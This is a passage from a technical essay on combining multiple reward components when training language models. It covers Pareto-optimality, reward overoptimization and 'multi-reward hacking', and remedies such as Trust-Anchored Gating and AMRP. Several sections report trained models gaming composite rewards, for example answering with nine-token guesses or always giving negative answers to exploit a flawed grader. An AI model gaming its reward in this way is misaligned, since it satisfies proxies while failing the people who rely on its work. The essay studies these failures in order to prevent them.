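This follows from ranking the alternatives by their last score, best first. Only the $u-1$ alternatives above the one in place $u$ can dominate it. The probability that none of them does is $p_{k-1,u}$, the chance that it is undominated among the first $u$ alternatives on the remaining $k-1$ scores. An alternative is equally likely to be in any of the $n$ places, so $p_{k,n}$ is the average of $p_{k-1,u}$ over $u = 1, \dots, n$.

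Multiplying by $n$ gives the expected number of undominated alternatives. For 100 alternatives with two scores, this number is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Repeating the recursion gives the following numbers.

| Number of components | Expected number undominated out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

With ten components, dominance eliminates only about six of 100 alternatives. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that, for large $n$, alternatives go from mostly dominated to mostly undominated when the number of components, $k$, is near the natural logarithm of the number of alternatives, $n$. For 100 alternatives, that logarithm is 4.6. The OCRia-1 model's composite reward has thirty-four terms. If they were independent and continuous, dominance would eliminate about half of the alternatives only if there were roughly $6 \times 10^{14}$ of them.

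Real component rewards are not independent. Fewer alternatives survive if the rewards mostly agree about which answers are good, when a single one may be best on everything, and more survive if the rewards conflict. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, report that with two components the expected number of survivors grows like $\log n$ when the scores are roughly independent and like $\sqrt{n}$ when they are negatively dependent. For 10,000 alternatives, ignoring constant factors, that is about 9 versus 100 survivors. With $d$ components, the corresponding rates are $(\log n)^{d-1}$ and $n^{1-1/d}$. Developers often combine rewards because they conflict, as correctness and brevity can, so the independent case may overstate how many alternatives dominance eliminates.

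Ties also change the count. If each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a formula that Jacobovic and Zuk derive gives about 25 Pareto-optimal alternatives out of 100 with two scores, and about 16 with ten. The 25 are the alternatives that score 1 on both, so they are as good as possible. Most of the 16 score 0 on at least one of the ten.

These numbers apply to a choice among finished alternatives, such as a hundred saved versions of a model. If the developers may also choose at random between versions, some undominated versions become dominated, as a4 does when a policy may mix a1 and a2. But there are infinitely many possible mixtures, and many of them are Pareto-optimal, so counting no longer measures how much Pareto-optimality rules out.

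### Adding a component

The table shows averages, but a related result holds in every case. Suppose $\pi$ is Pareto-optimal for components 1 to $m$, and the designers add component $m+1$.

1. If some policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ on the longer list, then $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ on each of the first $m$ components.
2. It can't be better on any of them, because it would then have dominated $\pi$ on the original list.
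3. So $\pi'$ ties with $\pi$ on all the original components and is better on the new one.

Adding a reward component can therefore make a Pareto-optimal policy dominated only if that policy tied with another on every existing component. This exception matters when scores are coarse. Adding a third binary score, for example, reduces the expected number of undominated alternatives from 25 to about 12.5, because it separates alternatives that used to tie.

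A developer can make a dominated policy Pareto-optimal by adding any reward component on which that policy alone scores best. The policy itself doesn't change, so this shouldn't count as progress. In the four-action example, a3 became Pareto-optimal this way when a safety reward was added, because it scored highest on that reward.

### When every policy is Pareto-optimal

Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to do well in any environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI gives each such environment a positive prior weight and chooses the actions with the highest weighted average of expected reward. Its expected return in each environment is a separate component, so AIXI is an extreme case of combining many components.

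Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that a policy chosen in this way is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof is essentially the weighted-sum argument, with prior probabilities as the weights.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto-optimal for this set of environments, so Pareto-optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Their proof supposes that a policy $\pi'$ dominates a policy $\pi$ and constructs a "buddy environment" for $\pi$.

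1. The two policies must at some point act differently after the same history, early enough for later rewards to count.
2. The buddy environment replays the observations and rewards of that history. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action, and 0 forever if it takes any other.
3. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\pi'$. A program can simulate the environment, so it is on the list of components, and $\pi'$ does not dominate $\pi$ after all.

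The buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller sets of environments too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later extended the proof to cover stochastic policies as well as deterministic ones.

Leike and Hutter also prove an extreme version of the point about regret. For any prior weights, they construct other positive weights whose optimal policy scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score under the original weights. They put most of the new weight on an environment where any departure from a chosen bad policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior therefore follows the bad policy and never learns that departing from it wouldn't have this effect.

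In a composite of three or four rewards, not every possible policy has a component that keeps it from being dominated, so the theorem does not apply. But the weighted-sum proof is the same in both settings, and in Hutter's setting it correctly proved a property that every policy has.

### Changing the scale of a component

Multiplying a reward component by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the Pareto-optimal set unchanged. Neither change affects how policies rank by expected return on that component, so the dominance relations stay the same.

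Rescaling a reward component can change which policy a given weighted sum selects, because multiplying a component by 100 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 100. In the four-action example with equal weights, scoring correctness out of 100 and brevity out of 1 selects a1, while swapping the two scales selects a2. Both actions are Pareto-optimal, so the theorem gives a developer no basis for choosing the units.

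Ichihara and colleagues prove that MO-GRPO removes this dependence on units, because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it can change how GRPO ranks the answers in a group, but never how MO-GRPO ranks them. Developers therefore don't have to tune the units by hand. MO-GRPO still doesn't find the right trade-off, because the spread of a reward among a model's current answers doesn't indicate how much that reward matters.

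Other transformations can change even the Pareto-optimal set. Suppose the designers replace each answer's brevity score with its square root. Single answers keep the same order on brevity, but the averages for mixtures change. The score of a4 rises from 0.3 to 0.55, while a mixture of a1 and a2 with the same correctness now averages 0.49. That mixture dominated a4 before the change, but no mixture dominates it now.

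### Sen's objection, and what can be said for the property

Economists have had a similar argument about Pareto-optimality as a standard for societies. Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), recounts how they came to rely on it. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded many economists that comparing one person's gain with another's loss had no scientific basis. Without such comparisons, they could call a change an improvement only if it hurt nobody. Sen objects that judging societies requires more than this criterion, which ignores how benefits are distributed. For instance, giving Alice the whole cake and Bob nothing is Pareto-optimal in Critch and Russell's example.

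The economists who took this view had a reason for stopping at Pareto-optimality, but a developer who trains on a weighted sum has already decided how much of one component is worth a unit of another. If the developer defends the result only as Pareto-optimal, they haven't justified that decision, even though it determined which policy training would favour.

In *The Standard of Living*, an earlier lecture, Sen (1985) accepts reasoning from dominance. If one life has more of some valued thing than another and no less of any, he accepts that it is better. He separates the choice of what to value from how much each thing is worth. His dispute with the Pareto principle in economics is about what to value, because the principle counts only people's utilities and he thinks that other things may matter in themselves. Even with the right things valued, he adds, dominance leaves many pairs of lives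 unranked and "will need supplementation by reasoning regarding relative importance".

He also notes that dominance reasoning is hard to apply to things that are sometimes good and sometimes bad. A language model's response length is one example, since a user may want a full proof in one conversation and a single word in the next. Sen suggests that such things usually matter only as means to something else, and that looking for the underlying aim may avoid the problem. For length, that aim might be to spare the reader unnecessary text.

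Pareto-optimality is defensible as a minimum standard if the components cover everything that matters and more of each is always better. Under those conditions, a policy that dominates another has a higher true reward for any positive weights, so developers can reject the dominated policy without first agreeing on the weights. Hutter makes a similarly modest claim in his paper on AIXI, calling Pareto-optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

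Rejecting dominated options can also save a lot of work. Chen and colleagues describe travellers looking for a cheap hotel near the beach. A search engine can remove any hotel if another is cheaper and no further from the beach, or closer and no more expensive, without asking the travellers how far they would walk to save ten euros. Dominance sometimes settles comparisons of training methods too. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics tests, GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length for the smallest model, so that result favours GDPO however one weighs the two.

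As Chen and colleagues remark, filtering for Pareto-optimality is most useful when it leaves few options. A developer with 100 saved models and two independent scores for each could expect to discard about 95 of them. With ten independent scores, about 94 models would remain, and the developer would have to choose among them by deciding how much each score matters.

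## What happens when the component rewards do not capture what is wanted?

Designers can rarely be sure that their component rewards cover everything that matters, or that more of each is always better. They tend to list the qualities they can measure, and a score may stop tracking a quality once training raises the score high enough. Even if every component is sound, the weights may favor the wrong one.

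### Leaving out something that matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an AI system whose objective depends on only some of the attributes of the world that its designer cares about. The designer's utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so lowering one attribute always frees resources that could raise another. The system gradually increases the value of this objective until it can go no higher.

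In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system maximises revenue plus engagement quality, and starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Objective | Utility |
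|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| On the way: (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| End: (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement were too low, then falls below its starting value. The final state is Pareto-optimal for revenue and engagement, and it remains so if the designer adds diversity and well-being, because no other state within the limit matches it on the first two. Testing for Pareto-optimality therefore can't show that the objective was incomplete, even if the test includes the missing attributes.

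Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles in some state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the system could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in the objective. They point out that this needn't be a disaster, but they also give a condition under which utility can end up arbitrarily low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is roughly that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad.

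For example, suppose that two attributes satisfy $x + y \le 0$ and that utility is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, so each further loss of either one does more harm than the last. The best state is $x = y = 0$, with a utility of −2. A system that maximises $x$ alone pushes $y$ to its minimum. Utility falls to about −20 if that minimum is −3, and to about −148 if it is −5. If utility were $x + y$, it would stay at 0 in both cases.

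The recommender doesn't quite meet the conditions of this theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. Lowering an attribute below zero increases its square, which uses resources instead of freeing them. The missing attributes therefore stop at 0, and the loss is limited.

The regret is also limited if the true reward is a weighted sum of components that each range from 0 to 1. Suppose the designers leave out components with a total true weight of $m$ and train on the rest in the right proportions. No policy beats the trained one on the included components, and the omitted ones contribute at most $m$, so the regret is at most $m$. But this bound may not hold if the true reward is nonlinear, because a quality can seem unimportant while there is plenty of it and matter a great deal once it is nearly gone.

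The assumption that all the attributes compete is strong for language models, because a model can often be polite without being less correct. If rudeness earns no extra reward, optimizing a composite that omits politeness doesn't drive politeness to its minimum, but it doesn't prevent politeness from declining either.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The designer can forbid the system to change anything outside its objective, but this is hard if nobody knows everything the objective leaves out. The KL penalty described earlier is a less selective version, since it discourages changes of every kind. The designer can also keep revising the objective to contain the attributes for which a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. In the recommender, these are revenue and engagement at (1, 1, 7, 7). At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four attributes are equal, and the designer should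 stop. Revising the objective is guaranteed to help only if the designer does it often enough and the system doesn't waste resources. If the system may be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

### Scores that stop tracking quality

A reward can be included in the combination and still fail to capture what is wanted. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) described *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* as the first study of this problem in combinations of reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of several other measures of wording and diversity.

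Maximising either reward alone, without a KL penalty, first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. The reward level at which the score peaked is called that reward's proxy point. The two rewards were correlated, and the pair of reward levels that gave the highest evaluation score differed from the proxy points found separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained the model to reach but not exceed the joint proxy points, while staying as close as possible to the original model. The algorithm learned the weights during training, raising a reward's weight when the reward fell short of its target and lowering it when the reward overshot. This gave better evaluation scores than the best fixed weights from ten trials.

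Setting the METEOR and intent targets 10% above their proxy points made the evaluation score worse. A policy that reaches both higher targets Pareto-dominates one that stops at the proxy points, so past those points Pareto-dominance on the two rewards favours the worse policy. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding the proxy points also requires some access to the true objective.

Later papers changed different parts of the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts it to a single learned reward model and uses a separate "gold" model to find the proxy point. The original method's convergence guarantee covered only averages over training, under idealised conditions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the final policy, but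 its constraints set minimum reward levels, so they don't stop a reward from passing its proxy point.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the known one, rather than looking for a turning point. The correlation is defined only over the reference model's behaviour, so it gives no information about behaviour that the reference model never shows.

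### When one reward is easier to earn

Training can also go wrong when both rewards measure something worth having. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy with three actions and two rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. Each reward is 0 or 1.

- The null action earns nothing.
- The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward. With probability $\eta$, it earns the primary reward too.
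- The primary action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$, and nothing if that fails.

The number $\eta$ measures how compatible the rewards are, and $\rho$ measures how often a serious attempt at the primary task succeeds. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, the primary action earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

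| Action | Primary reward | Auxiliary reward | Equal sum | True reward, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.190 |
| Primary | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.829 |

Both actions are Pareto-optimal. The equally weighted sum of the rewards favours the auxiliary action, but the true reward strongly favours the primary one. Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking. By their definition, it occurs if every policy that maximises the composite reward has a lower true reward than some policy that does not.

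Whether equal weights lead to hacking depends on the true reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum that favours the primary reward, hacking occurs exactly when $\rho$ times the primary weight is larger than the auxiliary weight. In the example, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is larger than 0.1. But if the true weights were 0.6 and 0.4 and $\rho$ were 0.5, the product would be 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so the auxiliary action would be the right choice.

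The paper's main theorem covers every symmetric way of combining the two rewards, meaning that swapping their values leaves the composite unchanged. It also assumes that the composite never falls when a reward rises and is higher for one success than for none. Under these assumptions, if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO converges to the auxiliary action from any starting policy. The proof follows the average update at each step and ignores sampling noise.

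The two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one only with probability $\rho$. The auxiliary action's expected composite reward is therefore higher by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ times the extra composite reward for earning one reward rather than none, which is 0.09 in the example. A symmetric rule favors the easier reward here because it does not encode which reward matters more.

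Here GRPO finds the policy that maximises the composite reward, and the weighted-sum theorem guarantees that this policy is Pareto-optimal. The mistake is in the weights. With exact maximisation, raising the primary reward's share of the weight from 50% to 53% would be enough to select the primary action.

In the example, GRPO converges slowly. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.05 on the auxiliary action and 0.45 on the primary one, GRPO at first favours the primary action and needs about 10,000 updates to raise the auxiliary action's probability to 0.99. A run that stops early can therefore achieve a much higher true reward than one that converges.

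### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues propose paying for auxiliary rewards only when the answer also earns one chosen reward, the anchor. With a single auxiliary reward $R_A$ and the primary reward $R_P$ as the anchor, their method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), uses

$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the value Li and colleagues use in their experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. In the example, the primary action now earns an average reward of 0.505 and the auxiliary action 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the primary action from any starting policy, for any positive $\lambda$, if $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

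They tested the method on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training | Pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
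| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Constraints, after Moskovitz and colleagues | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With equal weights, the model learned to write only a guess, about nine tokens long. TAG kept most of the gain from correctness-only training and shortened the answers by 44%. The constrained method did no better than equal weights, though Li and colleagues had adapted it to a different model and task.

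The equal-weights result is worse than the two-action example suggests, because it is also dominated. Its answers average nine tokens, so at most about 5% of them can reach 200 tokens, and at most about 26% can be correct. If the TAG model were made to finish with a guess whenever an answer was about to reach 200 tokens, all its answers would be short and at least 33.2% would be correct. This policy dominates the equal-weights model, so training stopped well short of the Pareto front as well as favouring the wrong reward.

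A second experiment replaced brevity with a reward for negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in a grading program. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B answered almost every problem with a negative number, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so no policy that always answers this way could have done much better. The model was therefore close to the Pareto front for the two listed rewards, even though it was useless for solving the problems. With TAG, pass@4 was 0.632.

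Lowering the weight on the flawed reward didn't reliably help. Weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary reward worked for the 4-billion-parameter model, which reached a pass@4 of 0.616, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed to 0.040. Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. When no sampled answer to a hard problem is correct, only the auxiliary reward varies between answers, and the division cancels its small weight, so the small weight gives no protection on the problems where the model most needs to learn.

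On programming problems with an extra reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, both models wrote faster programs and reached a slightly higher pass@4 with TAG than with correctness-only training. With equal weights, their programs were fast but often wrong.

### Choosing the anchor

Gating requires someone to decide which reward comes first. If the auxiliary reward were the anchor in the two-action example, a short wrong answer would earn 0.5 and a long correct answer would earn nothing. The auxiliary action would average 0.55 and the primary action 0.1, a much wider gap than under equal weights.

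Li and colleagues choose the anchor automatically. They train a copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure each copy's per-token KL divergence from the original model, using answers sampled from the copy. The reward whose copy has diverged least becomes the anchor. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will push the model towards strange behaviour that the original model almost never shows.

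This procedure picked correctness in every setting they tried. On mathematics, the auxiliary rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. When they measured in the other direction, by sampling from the original model, brevity appeared to move Qwen3-4B less than correctness did (0.15 against 0.68), because the original model's answers never include the new shortcut.

A small change in the model isn't evidence that a reward is important, and Li and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. For example, a reward for a format the model already uses would hardly change the model, so it would probably become the anchor. A developer who already knows that correctness comes first can choose correctness as the anchor.

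Even the right anchor can be too strict. If $\rho$ in the example were 0.01, serious attempts would almost always fail. The auxiliary action would then have a true reward of 0.190 and the primary action only 0.108, but TAG would still select the primary action.

### A composite that rises while accuracy falls

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the composite reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 2 points, twice as many as a correct answer that fails on both format and length. As these wrong answers came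 to dominate, fewer groups of sampled answers contained a correct one for GRPO to reinforce.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each reward $i$ it tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. It then multiplies three signals:

- *Shortfall*, $\operatorname{softplus}(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i))$, is large when a reward is below the average $\bar\mu$ of all the rewards.
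- *Volatility*, $1 + \lambda\sigma_i/\mu_i$, is large when a reward varies a lot relative to its mean. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)
- *Progress*, $\operatorname{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$, is large when a reward is falling and small when it is improving quickly.

Here $\operatorname{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth function that is always positive. The weights are proportional to the products and average 1. If the running means matched the values at step 40, with format and length equal, the shortfall signal alone would give accuracy about 13 times the weight of format or length. A correct answer would then receive a much higher reward than a wrong one that was short and well formatted.

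Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with equal fixed weights and with two versions of an earlier method, DRBO. DRBO-inverse raises the weights of low-scoring rewards, and DRBO-delta raises the weights of those improving most. These are the average scores out of 100 on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
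| DRBO-inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |

Both versions of DRBO dominate equal fixed weights, but AMRP does not, because it scores about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length. AMRP doesn't dominate DRBO-delta either. If format and length have equal weights, AMRP is better than DRBO-delta only when accuracy has more than about 73% of the total weight. Such a weighting may well be right for mathematics, where a wrong answer has little value even if its format and length are good. But AMRP's unweighted average of the three scores is 66.75, while DRBO-delta's is 80.74.

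Another set of fixed weights also dominates equal weights. When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards, the averages were 45.92, 97.17 and 97.06. These scores sum to 240, compared with 226 under equal weights, so the model trained on unequal weights did better on the equally weighted composite than the model trained on that composite.

These comparisons use benchmark scores, but the theorem about weighted sums concerns expected returns on the training prompts, and the benchmarks may differ from those prompts in difficulty and length. On harder problems, for example, a model may reach the length limit before it finishes, which lowers both its format and length scores. Dominance on the benchmarks is good evidence that training with equal weights worked poorly, but it doesn't prove dominance on the training prompts.

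AMRP had a clearer advantage on questions that require cited sources. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 65.72 for correctness and 85.39 for citations. These averages dominate those of equal weights and both DRBO methods.

AMRP's signals measure how a reward behaves in training, not how much it matters, so a flawed reward that scored poorly at first would also gain weight. Yuan and colleagues say their method doesn't validate the rewards. Stated priorities also have little effect on AMRP. When the researchers set it to give accuracy twice the weight of each other reward throughout training, its averages hardly changed, at 60.19, 69.83 and 68.74.

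### Which failures can a Pareto argument detect?

Accuracy can fall for three reasons. The policy may be dominated, it may be Pareto-optimal but make the wrong trade-off, or the component rewards may not capture what is wanted.

We can tell that a policy is dominated only if someone has found a better one to compare it with. In the run by Yuan and colleagues, the policy at step 35 didn't dominate the policy at step 40, because the sum of the format and length rewards was higher at step 40. Only other training runs showed that equal weights had given a poor result on all three benchmark averages.

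Checking for dominance can't reveal a wrong trade-off between rewards. In the two-action example, neither action is dominated, and identifying the auxiliary one as the wrong choice requires the true weights. Li and colleagues write that Pareto-optimality among the rewards is "not sufficient" when the standard is an unknown true reward.

If the components miss the aim, dominance may fail to rank the policies, as with the recommender, or may favour the worse one, as with METEOR and intent past their proxy points. Adding an independent reward can help reveal the problem. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator only on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its prompt. The CLIP score rose by 7.27% in 400 steps, while a separate score for human preference fell by 4.38%. This is a trade-off between the two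 scores, so dominance doesn't settle whether the trained model is worse.

Ba and colleagues built their own method around dominance. For each prompt, it finds the undominated images among those generated and trains the model to move towards their scores. They report that people preferred its images in nearly 80% of comparisons. The method also relies on considering only images that are acceptable to viewers, and on a separate vision-language model that checks for early signs of damage. If the images start to deteriorate, this model removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. When Li and colleagues adapted the method to language-model rewards without such a monitor, its pass@4 on the brevity task collapsed to 0.203.

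The distinction also affects what developers should do next. Better optimisation can help if a policy is dominated because training stopped short, but it can make the result worse if the composite reward has the wrong weights or components. In the two-action example, a faster algorithm would only converge on the auxiliary action sooner.

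## What would show that a composite reward is effective?

To claim more than Pareto-optimality, a developer needs evidence about the true reward or about the policy that training selects. A few theorems provide part of that evidence under stated assumptions, and the rest has to come from experiments.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. His theorem applies equally well to a designer with several component rewards. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and makes two assumptions:

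- The designer ranks lotteries by the expected value of some overall utility $U$, and each component $u_i$ also ranks them by its expected value.
- If two lotteries have the same expected value on every component, the designer is indifferent between them.

Therefore $U = w_1u_1 + \dots + w_mu_m$ plus a constant. If the designer also always prefers a lottery to one it dominates, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

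The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Each utility is then a vector with one entry per outcome, and so is the difference $d$ between two lotteries' probabilities. By the second assumption, if $d$ is orthogonal to every $u_i$, it is also orthogonal to $U$. The same holds for any vector whose entries add up to zero, because every such vector is proportional to a difference between two lotteries. So, by linear algebra, $U$ is a linear combination of the $u_i$ and a constant vector.

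The second assumption fails when a designer judges answers by the product of correctness and format, as in the earlier example of a gated reward. Two policies can have the same average correctness and format scores but differ in how often an answer succeeds on both, so no weighted sum of the two scores expresses the designer's aim.

The theorem therefore gives a reason to accept the linear form in premise 2, but it doesn't provide the weights. Given that form, a designer can work out the weights by judging trade-offs between components. If the designer would give up at most 0.3 of brevity for 0.1 of correctness, then correctness has three times the weight of brevity (0.75 and 0.25). With $m$ components, $m-1$ independent judgements of this kind determine all the ratios. The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, so it does not cover parties with differing beliefs.

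### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified extra rewards that can speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

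$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted total of the shaping rewards is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

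For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for repairing a program, and its potential is 0.5 while it has the bug's location and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, finding the bug adds 0.5 to the agent's reward, and losing the location or finishing the repair subtracts 0.5. If the designer rewarded finding the bug but never took that reward back, the agent could earn more by repeatedly losing and finding the bug than by repairing the program. Ng, Harada and Russell cite a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, because it wasn't penalized for riding away from the goal.

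They also prove that any extra reward that depends only on the transition but does not have this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

All policies score the same on a potential-based component, so it can't make a dominated policy Pareto-optimal or compete with correctness. It suits hints about progress, but not a goal designers want for its own sake, such as brevity. It has no effect if GRPO adds up the rewards of each whole answer, because every answer to a prompt gets the same extra amount and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the algorithm credits individual steps. The potential must be zero at the end of every answer, including one cut off at a length limit, or policies are no longer guaranteed to score the same.

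### A composite for accuracy and calibration

Some composites have an optimum that is provably what the designers want. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to give an answer together with its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. They want it to be accurate and also calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

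$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. The best policy therefore chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

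Pareto-optimality for accuracy and the Brier score would not ensure this. Suppose the model can always give an answer that is certain to be wrong, but can never be certain that an answer is right. A policy that always answers wrongly with zero confidence then has a perfect Brier score, and it is Pareto-optimal because any policy with higher accuracy has a worse Brier score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could encourage this behaviour.

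The weights also matter. If correctness has weight $\lambda$ and the Brier term has weight 1, honest confidence earns $\lambda p - p(1-p)$. This rises with $p$ over the whole range only if $\lambda$ is at least 1, a condition the paper's equal weights just meet. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.04, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score breaks the guarantee for any finite $\lambda$, even though honest confidence minimises both penalties. With $\lambda = 1$, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The appendix extends the proof from the Brier score to other bounded penalties that honest confidence minimises. It has some sign errors, but they don't affect the result.

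In one experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were removed. The table gives results for these questions and averages for six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
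|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The composite greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy on the training task has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop from 63.0% to 62.1% could be due to chance. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

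Training on mathematics gave weaker results. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy, but a separate confidence model did equally well on this measure. On other kinds of questions, accuracy was 50.9% with the composite reward and 52.5% with correctness alone. The theorem describes the best policy for the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee good results on other questions.

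### Floors and strict priority

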